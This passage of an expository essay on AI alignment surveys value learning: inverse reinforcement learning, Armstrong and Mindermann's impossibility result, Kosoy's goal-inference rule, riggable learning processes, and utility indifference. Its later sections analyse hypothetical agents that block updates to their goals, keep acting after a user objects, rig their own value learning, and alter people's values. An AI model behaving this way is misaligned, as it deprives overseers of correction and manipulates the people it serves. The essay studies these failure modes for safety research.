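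A model can also agree with people's moral judgements but differ about the motives behind the behaviour being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character as people did, but rated whistleblowers as more helpful and less self-interested than people did. Such a model might diverge from people in a future where motives mattered more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also tend to have more extreme preferences than people in moral dilemmas, and that their judgements change with the language and framing of the question.

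Equation 10 also requires modelling how Anna might change her mind as she explores. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people who read online comments about three topics. The models changed position more often than the people but by smaller amounts, and they couldn't tell which comments people would find convincing. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models were also more easily swayed by other people's opinions.

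Hibbard's learner would observe people for much longer than these researchers did and would search for a program that explained all their behaviour, so it could well do better. But nobody could check its predictions about futures unlike anything that has happened, which is where the method could improve most on a survey.

### Whether the questioning could hurt anyone

Peng and colleagues say one advantage of simulated people is that researchers can put them through harmful scenarios "without ethical risk". That may be reasonable for a language model filling in a questionnaire, but it is much less obvious for a program that reproduces a person's mind in detail. According to Kosoy's theory, simulating a misfortune in that much detail makes it happen to the person.

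Hibbard's method would expose modelled people to much misfortune. To learn that a famine is bad, the agent simulates the people living through it and then sends Anna to look. It repeats this for every plan it considers, including the terrible ones it will reject. Replacing the simulations with rough estimates, as Ogren suggests, would make the ratings less reliable. Hibbard proposes that the real people consent to being modelled in exchange for having their values count in the AI's decisions, but their consent wouldn't obviously cover what happens to the copies.

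### The comparison with *Human Compatible*

In Stuart Russell's book, a beneficial machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it must learn from behaviour. In Hibbard's design, the ratings provide that objective. Russell also writes that a machine could in principle learn a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth, as Hibbard's agent would.

Russell suggests that people might watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard, who had worked on scientific visualisation, would rather let people explore the futures. A bigger difference is that Russell's viewers are real people rather than models. Their reactions involve no modelling error, but they can watch only a few films. Modelled people could rate as many futures as computing time allowed.

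Russell warns against machines that engineer human preferences, and against people becoming feeble through heavy dependence on AI. Hibbard agrees about the first danger, and treats both as questions to put to the modelled people. He wonders how people today would rate a future in which their values had changed, or one without challenges.

He also acknowledges that his 2012 paper didn't cite research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. His agent uses behaviour to learn what Anna would say, then takes her number at face value. If the real Anna would say 0.8 to be polite, a perfect model of her would too.

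## Inferring a utility function from what a person does

Kosoy's protocol doesn't involve asking Anna for a rating. If she says 0.8 to be polite, the protocol treats the remark as one more action, like opening a window or putting on a jumper, and looks for the goal that best explains all her actions. It doesn't have to assume that what she says is true, but it does need a rule for inferring goals from behaviour, and that rule can't itself be inferred from behaviour, however much is observed.

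### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists already had a method similar to inverse reinforcement learning, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics.

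Both fields have to assume something about how people turn wants into choices. The usual assumption is that people choose well but with some noise, as in MacDermott and colleagues' formula with β set to 1:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(value of the choice)

Suppose the person in the room takes tea on 80 per cent of afternoons and coffee on the rest. The ratio is 4 to 1, so tea must be worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than coffee. The value of a choice includes the rewards the person expects later, so the method can also work for someone who walks to a distant shop to buy tea.

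The method works well on some large problems. Google researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Researchers can also use an inferred reward function to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Economists estimated what Danes want from cars while Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then calculated how people would respond to lower taxes.

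But choices don't completely determine the rewards, even if the assumption about noise is true. Adding 10 to all the utilities, or doubling them, leaves an agent's preferences the same, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out. This is harmless when there is only one person to serve.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a more serious ambiguity. Suppose a reward function gives a person 5 extra points for walking through the kitchen door and takes them back when the person leaves, or gradually if they stay. As long as the house stays the same, the bonus always cancels out, so the person behaves exactly as they would without it. But if a machine adopted this reward function and installed a revolving door, it could earn 5 points each time it steered the person through the door and straight back into the hall.

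Watching people in many different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity if they always choose well. But people sometimes choose badly, which causes a worse problem.

### One cup of tea, three explanations

Suppose the person chooses tea every afternoon, although coffee is just as easy to get. They may want tea and choose well, want coffee and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing and follow the rule "choose tea".

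| Goal | How the person chooses | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Takes the best option | Bringing tea |
| Coffee | Takes the worst option | Bringing coffee |
| None | Follows a rule, whatever the goal | Nothing in particular |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour on every afternoon, so further observation can't separate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits the person if p(R) equals the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. Their first theorem is that, for any policy, every reward function belongs to some pair that fits. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that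 ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

The machine can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. If the worst were 10 points, the machine could be losing 5 or more.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. Suppose the shortest description of the person's policy takes a million bits. Every pair that fits must take nearly that many, since running the planner on the reward function gives back the policy. But three pairs need hardly any more:

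1. The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs this policy.
2. The person wants to do exactly what this policy does, and takes whatever action is most rewarding at once.
3. The person wants to avoid doing what this policy does, and takes whatever action is least rewarding at once.

If a person repeatedly chooses tea, it is hard to tell whether they want tea or want to do exactly what they do. Over a whole life the two differ, because someone who wants only to do what they already do can never make a mistake, and a machine has no way to help them.

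The sensible explanation also has an opposite. Suppose the person likes comfort and plans fairly well, but puts things off. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner describes a person who hates comfort and plans badly in exactly the way that produces the same behaviour. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument, because if people's brains do something like planning towards goals, then a goal and a biased planner may be the shortest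 description of what people do. Even then, the degenerate pairs would be only slightly longer, and the choice of programming language could make the opposite pair shorter.

They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning, and that no observation can provide these. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

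### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy thinks that inferring goals from behaviour is possible. Her 2022 rule gives each utility function U a probability:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the person by U)

K(U) is again the length of the shortest description of U. A goal becomes more probable if it is simple, and if few policies would achieve it as well as the person does. (The agency score is the base-2 logarithm of the right-hand side for the best-fitting goal.)

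Suppose someone sets out a mug of tea and a mug of coffee every afternoon, with labels, and changes which is on the left. Over ten afternoons, the person takes the tea each time. There are 1,024 possible sequences of left and right, and for now they are all equally likely under a random policy. With invented lengths for the goals, the rule gives:

| Goal | Length | Random policies that do as well | Weight | Probability |
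|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 5 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 32 | 98.2 per cent |
| Nothing | 1 bit | All | 0.5 | 1.5 per cent |
| Exactly these ten moves | 14 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.2 per cent |
| Coffee | 5 bits | All | 0.03 | 0.1 per cent |

The rule almost rules out coffee as a goal, because the person has done as badly as possible by that goal and every random policy does at least as well. The goal of making exactly these ten moves fits the person's behaviour perfectly but takes too long to describe.

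It is harder to exclude the hypothesis that the person wants nothing. If simple policies are more likely to come up at random, as they must be for Kosoy's measure to give stones a low score, then "take the mug marked tea" might have a probability of 1/64. The weight of the hypothesis that the person wants tea then falls from 32 to 2, and its probability falls to about 79 per cent, while the probability that the person wants nothing rises to about 20 per cent. This seems right, since a simple machine could sort mugs by their labels. A person who also goes out in the rain when the tea runs out, and borrows some when the shop is shut, gives much better evidence of a goal.

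None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows any planner, including one that always picks the worst option. Kosoy allows only people who achieve their goals better than most random policies would, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption is mild, and it's hard to see how anyone could help a person for whom it was false. But it is about people in general, and a particular person may be consistently bad at getting one of the things they want.

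### Mistakes that people keep making

Suppose the person comes home to a cold room every evening and turns the thermostat up to 30, believing this heats the room faster. By the time they notice, the room is at 25 degrees, although they like it at 21.

If the machine has information only about the dial, it will probably infer that the person likes 25. Suppose that goal takes 8 bits to describe and that one random policy in 2¹⁴ achieves it as well as the person does. The goal's weight is then 2^(−8) × 2¹⁴ = 64. Kosoy's 2023 variant also allows for false beliefs, but "likes 21 and thinks the dial controls the speed" takes longer to describe, say 14 bits. If it fits equally well, its weight is 2^(−14) × 2¹⁴ = 1.

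Suppose the machine also knows that the person opens the window and grumbles about the heat when the room reaches 25 degrees. These acts support the other explanation but not the goal of 25 degrees, whose weight is still 64 at best. If only one random policy in 2²⁴ now does as well as the person's under the other explanation, that explanation's weight is 2^(−14) × 2²⁴ = 1,024, which makes it at least 16 times as probable as the goal of 25 degrees.

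The inference therefore treats a habitual mistake as a value unless it conflicts with something else the person does or would do. Many mistakes do conflict in this way. Kosoy points out that when people learn about their irrational behaviour, they recognise it as irrational and usually change it, if it matters enough to be worth the effort. For example, someone who learned how thermostats work would stop turning the dial to 30.

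Other habits are harder to classify because people keep them up after learning the truth. *New year, new research agenda post*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that a model could predict a smoker well by treating cigarettes as something they want, although the smoker would like others to see the smoking as an addiction. The essay proposes letting such higher-order preferences gradually revise the rules by which the machine interprets people. Kosoy's rule doesn't treat these preferences separately. It counts the wish to stop only through what it makes the smoker do or say, such as buying nicotine patches, and weighs that against their smoking 20 cigarettes a day.

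A preference for simple goals might filter out biases, since a full list of someone's biases is long. This may work for biases like the influence of people's social security numbers on how much they will pay for chocolate. It is less promising for laziness or impatience, which are simple to describe. For example, avoiding the dentist is a simpler goal than having healthy teeth, and it fits some people's behaviour better.

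In the essay's other, more alarming example, a machine's model of people leaves out the possibility of manipulating them. If people give the machine high ratings when it deceives them, it will infer that they love being deceived.

### How wrong the assumptions can be

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied how much error inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate in its assumptions about people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which a model of behaviour still leads to the right reward function even though people behave differently from the model. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can defeat any guarantee of accurate inference. An arbitrarily small error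 about how much people discount the future or how their environment works can do the same.

Under the formula for noisy choices, small differences in behaviour can greatly change the inferred preference. If the person takes coffee on one afternoon in 1,000, the formula puts the utility of tea 6.9 above that of coffee. If they take coffee on one afternoon in a million, the gap is 13.8, twice as large. The two rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and over a year the person would probably take tea every afternoon in either case. Someone who picks up the wrong mug by mistake once in a thousand days will therefore seem to care much less about tea than they do.

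Skalse and Abate conclude that reliable inference in the real world may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee. Their theorems are about the standard models, so they don't apply directly to Kosoy's rule, which isn't one of them. Her rule doesn't assume a particular kind of noise, which may make it more robust. But it depends on how many policies do at least as well as the person, and that number could also change sharply with small changes in behaviour.

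Inferring beliefs and goals together is also difficult. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that agents' motivations could be identified almost perfectly from their behaviour in a navigation task, but their belief systems could be identified less than half the time. The paper suggests asking the agents to explain their decisions, since conversation may reveal what actions don't. That would bring back some of Hibbard's questions, although the answers would now be evidence to explain.

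### What a program adds to a record

A record of behaviour covers only what happened. The person in the room has never had to choose between tea and sleep, so no record shows what they would do if a doctor told them tea was keeping them awake.

Even complete knowledge of what an agent wants may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems whose utility an observer can see but whose model of the world is hidden. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each works out for its usual patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of the world can agree on everything the AI has observed but differ about these new patients. One model gives the first treatment a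 20 per cent success rate and the second 80 per cent, while the other gives them 80 and 40 per cent. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

They also derive the exact condition under which past behaviour rules out a choice. The condition tends to be easier to meet if the new circumstances were common among the past cases. It will be hard to meet for the futures that a powerful AI might bring about.

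Having the person's program removes this particular problem, because a program specifies a response to every possible history of sights and sounds, including histories that contain the doctor's advice or a clear explanation of thermostats. Kosoy's protocol can take the program as it was before the AI first influenced the user and work out what that user would have done in situations that arose later or never arose.

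Kosoy expects "behaviour" to include more than visible actions. In a more developed version of the theory, agents choose which computations to run as well as how to move, and she speculates that the agency measure would then treat some of a person's mental life as actions and observations. A smoker's unspoken regret about a cigarette could then count as evidence about their utility function.

But the program doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which already assumes that the machine knows the person's whole policy. Someone who wants coffee and always chooses wrongly would do so in every imaginable situation. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which experiments on behaviour could, in principle, identify a goal. The experimenter must be free to design the environments, and a program does allow unlimited experiments. But the agent must also, among other things, pursue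 its goal optimally, and a program can't make the person do that.

### Pursuing the same goals better

A machine that only imitated the person would turn the thermostat up to 30 every evening. Inverse reinforcement learning usually aims for behaviour as good as the person's, or better only because it is less noisy. Superimitation aims to achieve the person's own goals significantly better than the person does.

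Kosoy herself points out a difficulty with this. The better someone pursues a goal, the more precisely their behaviour reveals it, but the less a machine can improve on what they do. If they pursue it badly, the machine could help more, but it may infer the wrong goal. Suppose the person's handling of the heater scores 0.80 by their own goal, and perfect handling would score 1. If the machine infers that they like the room slightly warmer than they do and pursues that goal perfectly, the result might score only 0.75 by their own goal, which is worse than if the machine had left the heater alone.

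Kosoy's answer is to give the machine an advantage over the person it imitates. A person can do nearly as well as their means allow, and so reveal their goal clearly, while a machine with better means can still improve on them. The advantage could be additional actions and observations, such as adjusting the heater every minute of the night and reading a thermometer on every wall. Kosoy finds this somewhat disappointing, because a superhuman AI ought to be better at thinking too.

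Her preferred advantage for the machine is computing power. If agents choose which computations to run, a machine with better hardware can run the person's computations faster, or run some that the person never could. The person opens the window when the room feels stuffy, while a machine pursuing the same goal can work through a week of weather forecasts and every combination of window and heater settings.

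How well this works depends on how far human errors come from limited resources. Forgetting the heater fits that description, since a person with more attention would remember it. It is less clear that a smoker is doing the best a human brain can do. A machine with abilities the person lacks will also reach outcomes the person never had to consider, so the inferred goal has to rank those correctly too.

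### Whether there is only one goal to find

Kosoy's rule assigns probabilities to many utility functions, and several may fit almost equally well. This hardly matters for a stone, which has no correct utility function. She conjectured that the correct utility function is essentially unique for a highly goal-directed agent.

The conjecture concerns a perfect agent of the AIXI type. If its policy is the best one for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, then they should be locally equivalent. This means that every possible endless history has an opening stretch such that, for all histories that begin with that stretch:

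U₁ = α · U₂ + β, with α greater than 0

The numbers α and β may differ between stretches, but within each stretch the two functions must agree up to scale and starting point.

One reader asked whether a looser relation would be enough, such as U₁ being the cube of U₂, since cubing preserves the order of outcomes. Kosoy replied that cubing changes the expected values. Suppose an agent can either take a utility of 0.5 for certain or toss a coin for 0.9 or nothing. The coin toss is worth 0.45 on average, so the agent takes the certain option. After cubing, the certain option is worth 0.125 and the coin toss about 0.36, so the agent would toss the coin.

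The same reader's next objection refuted the conjecture as stated. One can change any utility function to give 0 to everything that follows some action the agent never takes. The agent still has no reason to take that action, so its policy is still the best one, but the two functions now give different values to everything that could happen after that action. Kosoy accepted this and suggested ways to repair the conjecture.

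Another reader then found a different kind of counterexample. It uses two utility functions that both depend on how long a history keeps repeating the same opening pattern, but value extra repetitions at different rates. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, always taking the same action is best for both, yet no choice of α and β makes the functions agree near the history in which the pattern never ends. Kosoy says other versions of the conjecture may still be true.

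An earlier conjecture of Kosoy's is weaker but would be more useful. She proposed that if two goals both explain the behaviour of a sufficiently intelligent agent, the best policy for one is also nearly the best for the other. If so, a machine that picked the wrong goal would do little harm. Kosoy thinks her formal statement of this conjecture is also false, but that a corrected version may hold.

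The counterexample with the untaken action matters for superimitation. Suppose the person never opens the sealed panel on the heater. Their behaviour may then be little evidence of how they would rank the possible results of opening it. An ordinary imitator wouldn't need to know, because it would leave the panel shut too, but a machine with better tools might open it. The preference for simple goals offers some protection, because a special clause about the panel makes a goal longer. But a clause that adds 10 bits makes a goal only about a thousand times less probable.

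### Whether people have utility functions at all

All these methods assume that a person has a utility function, but people often seem not to have one. Someone may resolve every night to get up at six and decide every morning to stay in bed, and a single fixed ranking of outcomes can't easily account for both decisions. Perhaps a person is several agents with different goals, existing either together or one after another.

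Theorems about rational choice don't settle the matter. They show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, another forum essay, points out that these theorems assume the agent has preferences over outcomes, and that there is little reason to assume this. A robot that only twitches, for example, may have no such preferences.

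Kosoy finds the evidence from behavioural economics "deeply unconvincing". She suspects much of it wouldn't replicate. She also thinks irrational behaviour is a poor guide to what people want because, as with the thermostat, people tend to stop behaving irrationally when they notice they're doing it. The theory could be extended to cover conflicting selves, or the selves might cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

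Her main reply is that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned, in the sense of being safe or good, already assumes that people have values, at least roughly, and can choose a design by them. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which isn't perfectly well defined because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers still use the concept without difficulty.

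The reply shows that we can't discuss alignment without some notion of human values, but a rough notion may not be enough for a machine that optimises. Counting a few more particles at the sun's edge hardly moves its centre of mass, but two utility functions that agree about ordinary life could still lead a sufficiently capable machine to bring about very different futures.

People also don't always recognise their own irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the machine infers people's real preferences from what they would do after learning more, its answer may depend on who teaches them and in what order.

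Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values and that rational people need not maximise expected utility. They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. Suppose someone can't decide between a job abroad and staying near their elderly parents. If the two options had equal utility, raising the salary by £100 a year would settle the choice. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that the options aren't equal and that neither is better.

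Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. Much of the second stage would then be unnecessary, because nobody would have to infer a modelled human's complete utility function. This approach suits an assistant with limited duties better than the superintelligence Kosoy has in mind, which would have to choose between futures that no existing role covers.

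Kosoy's method can represent loyalty, promises and respect for social roles, as long as they show in what a person would do. It has more trouble with someone who has no ranking between two options, such as a job and their parents. Her rule would still favour some utility function, and that function would rank the two. A designer could instead keep every utility function that fits well and let the machine act only when all of them agree. The machine would then leave that decision to the person, but it would also do nothing in many other cases where they would have welcomed help.

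## What goes wrong when the second-stage agent acts

A utility function gives the second-stage agent a reason to change the world, and the people whose values define that function are part of the world. Suppose the agent can try to build a future that Anna would rate 0.9. The attempt succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves a future she would rate 0.2, so the average is 0.55. Suppose the agent can also leave her with the 0.2 future and use drugs or years of careful persuasion to alter her until she rates it 1.0, and that this always works.

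| | Scored by Anna's values in that future | Scored by her values at the reference time |
|---|---|---|
| Try to build the good future | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Alter Anna | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the agent counts Anna's future ratings, it alters her to raise them. It would do so even if the method worked only 45 per cent of the time and otherwise left her rating at 0.2, because her expected rating would still be 0.56. Hibbard noticed this flaw in his first rating equation and compared it to the behaviour of Dewey's reinforcement learners, which rearrange the world to collect reward. His second equation uses Anna's values at the reference time, so the ratings she would give after being altered don't count.

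The agent may still have other reasons to manipulate people. Suppose the building plan fails half the time because Anna's neighbours oppose it, and altering the neighbours would raise its chance of success to 90 per cent and its average to 0.83. The agent will alter them unless the people on the list would rate such a future much lower. But someone exploring that future on a short visit may not notice what happened to the neighbours.

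### Learning values while acting on them

An agent that is still learning its values already has provisional ones, which give it a reason to prefer learning some values over others. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that manipulate the process that sets their values. His example, borrowed from the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to produce. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

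A badly designed agent judges every outcome by its present half-and-half values. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, worth 0.5 by those values. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

One remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will have when it occurs, which makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But if the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying officially undecided is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been eager to ask, and would have given up some utility for the chance.

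Under Armstrong's proposed condition, "conservation of expected ethics", the agent's actions must not change the probability it expects, on average, to assign to each utility function later. Asking a question can still move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both answers equally likely beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs already work this way, since someone who knows that future evidence will convince them of something should already believe it.

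This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. Its expected utility is 1.5. A reliable person is about to tell it that whichever is harder to make is the right one, which would reduce its expected utility to 1. The agent will avoid hearing this, even though the probability that cakes are the right thing to make stays at 0.5. So the condition must also hold given any particular fact, such as "cakes are easy to make". Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

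### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave a general account of such failures. They define a learning process as a rule that says how probable each reward function R is after a complete interaction history h. It is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it will end up with on average:

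Σ P(h | policy) · Σ P(R | h) · R is the same for every policy

The same must hold from any point partway through a history. A process is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger property, if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent merely discovers those facts. Writing μ for a possible environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

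| What the child believes | The learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Riggable |

In the coin-toss case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the child can't change the average answer by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer, and no fact about the world makes that answer right.

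An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. For example, a chess program might play white or black depending on a coin toss, and get a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap them, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

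Riggable processes lead to a stranger behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty, in which an agent follows one policy even though another is guaranteed to do better by every reward function it might learn. In the riggable case, suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from medicine. By either reward function, the child would have scored a point more by asking the father and then pursuing the same career.

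Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if replacing its reward functions with others, while preserving the averages between them, can make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

They trained simple agents on a small grid with the money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further off. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. For comparison, they trained a second agent for which the right career was whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent asked her. The table shows both agents' scores, measured by the mother's answer.

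| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | The comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The comparison agent illustrates a general way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which is to define what the agent should learn by what would have happened had it never been switched on. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can put its own reward function there. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, it can still write one, but doing so gives it no information about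 what would have been there.

Scoring by values at the reference time fixes those values before the agent starts, so nothing the agent does can change them. Kosoy's protocol also has roughly this uninfluenceable form. In each hypothesis, the AI takes the user's goals from before its own influence began, and evidence only shifts weight between hypotheses. Kosoy points out that even if the AI took its user apart, this wouldn't change which programs had been running before it started.

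### What a fixed reference time leaves out

The drawback is that the values stay as they were. A user chosen in 1750 might have seen nothing wrong with slavery. An AI serving that user's goals would have kept acting on that view after the user's grandchildren rejected it, unless the user had wanted the AI to learn from them.

Errors can also become permanent. Suppose the model predicts that Ben would rate a plan 0.7 when he would really rate it 0.1. Ben protests once the plan begins, but this is after the reference time, so it doesn't correct the error. The obvious improvement is to keep the reference time fixed but let later evidence correct the agent's beliefs about what Ben valued then.

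This works for an agent that weighs all its hypotheses, but Hibbard's learner keeps only the most probable program. Suppose a program in which Anna says yes because she is comfortable has a probability of 60 per cent, and one in which she is only being polite has 40. Without further evidence, the learner will use the first. If the agent runs a test that settles the question, the chance that the learner uses the first falls from 100 to 60 per cent. The process is therefore riggable, and an agent that took this into account when planning could keep a conclusion that suits it by never running the test.

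Closing the list of people removes the reward for creating people who are delighted with anything, but it also leaves out everyone born later. If dead members count as 0, every future scores 0 once the last listed person has died, so the agent has no reason to prefer a flourishing world to an empty one after that. If people at the reference time could instead rate futures beyond their own deaths, later generations would matter exactly as much as those people cared about them. The same is true of Kosoy's single user.

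### Updating the values

Hibbard thought the agent should periodically redefine its utility function to keep up with births and people's changing values, though he acknowledged that this could be risky. If the agent expects to be scored by future redefinitions, it again has a motive to alter people, since altering Anna before the next update would earn 1.0 afterwards.

Hibbard therefore makes the updates part of the agent's definition, so they happen whether or not its current utility function favours them. The agent plans as if its current function will last for ever, so it gains nothing by shaping the next one.

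But the plan then depends on a false assumption, and a capable agent might discover that this assumption is false. Its model of the world may include the computer that carries out the updates. Suppose that, measured by its present goals, keeping those goals would have a value of 0.8 and accepting an update would have a value of 0.6. An agent that could predict this would block the update if doing so reduced the value of keeping its goals by less than 0.2.

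Armstrong offers a way to remove that incentive. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its score becomes:

v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

Suppose the agent expects 0.7 from the new function and would have expected 0.8 from the old one. Its new score is v − 0.7 + 0.8, which averages 0.8, exactly what it would have expected without the switch. Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues u as if nothing were going to change, then pursues v, and gains nothing by preventing or encouraging the switch. (To give "if it doesn't" a definite meaning, the signal to switch passes through a random device with a minute chance of blocking it permanently.)

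Indifference also has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to protect the equipment that updates it, and may take it apart for materials. It might also build other agents that lack such equipment. And it will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a slight gain now. If people are about to start caring about the garden, an agent that hasn't been updated yet will dig it up to make the room slightly warmer.

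Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Designers of a second-stage agent would have to decide how to find people in a program before anyone has seen it.

### Combining goals from several hypotheses

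Kosoy's AI has a further problem, because it derives a utility function from every hypothesis it keeps, and each one comes with an arbitrary scale. Suppose the user in hypothesis A likes the window open and the user in hypothesis B likes it shut:

| | A (probability 60 per cent) | B (probability 40 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0 |
| Half open | 0.9 | 8 |
| Shut | 0 | 10 |

Weighting these numbers by probability gives 0.6 for open, 3.74 for half open and 4 for shut. Shut scores highest only because B's numbers happen to be larger.

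Kosoy suggests normalising the functions somehow. If the machine rescales each one to run from 0 to 1, half open scores highest, at 0.86, against 0.6 for open and 0.4 for shut. This seems sensible here, but the method is sensitive to extremes. If B also assigned −1,000 to a possible catastrophe, rescaling would squeeze B's scores for the three window settings into the top hundredth of the scale, and A would in effect determine the choice.

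Her alternative is a vote in which each hypothesis gets votes in proportion to its prior probability. The AI would use a maximal lottery, which picks a policy at random, with the probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average in such a vote. Voting needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake. Open beats half open by 60 votes to 40, so the AI would open the window even if, under hypothesis B, the draught would kill the user.

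### Why the agent might not accept correction

Uninfluenceable learning protects the user's values from the AI, but it also limits the user's ability to correct a mistake. The AI treats a later objection only as evidence about the values it has already committed to serving.

Suppose the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that its plan serves those values, and the user tells it to stop. The AI estimates that users object to 90 per cent of bad plans and, out of confusion or a change of heart, to 10 per cent of good ones. An objection is therefore nine times as likely if the plan is bad, so the odds that the plan is good fall from 999:1 to 111:1. The AI is still 99.1 per cent sure and may well carry on.

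Kosoy listed as a weakness of PreDCA that once the AI is confident it has identified the right people, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility function demands. If a user cares a great deal about staying in charge, the inferred function will reflect this only if the inference is right, but correction is meant to help when the inference is wrong.

She also doubts that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its designers modify it, is well defined. Designers want it in case they get the AI's goals wrong, but they could get the corrigibility wrong too. She thinks the idea makes sense only once someone specifies which parts of the design are reliable. She is right that no safeguard can protect against every mistake. Still, an off switch seems easier to get right than a complete theory of human values, which is why people want one.

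### A limit on harm

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle specifies what has to be reliable. It requires that the AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user carried on alone, as judged by the user's own beliefs. For any moment at which someone might measure the result, let the shortfall be the value the user would have achieved alone minus the value with the AI acting, or zero if the AI does better. The principle is then:

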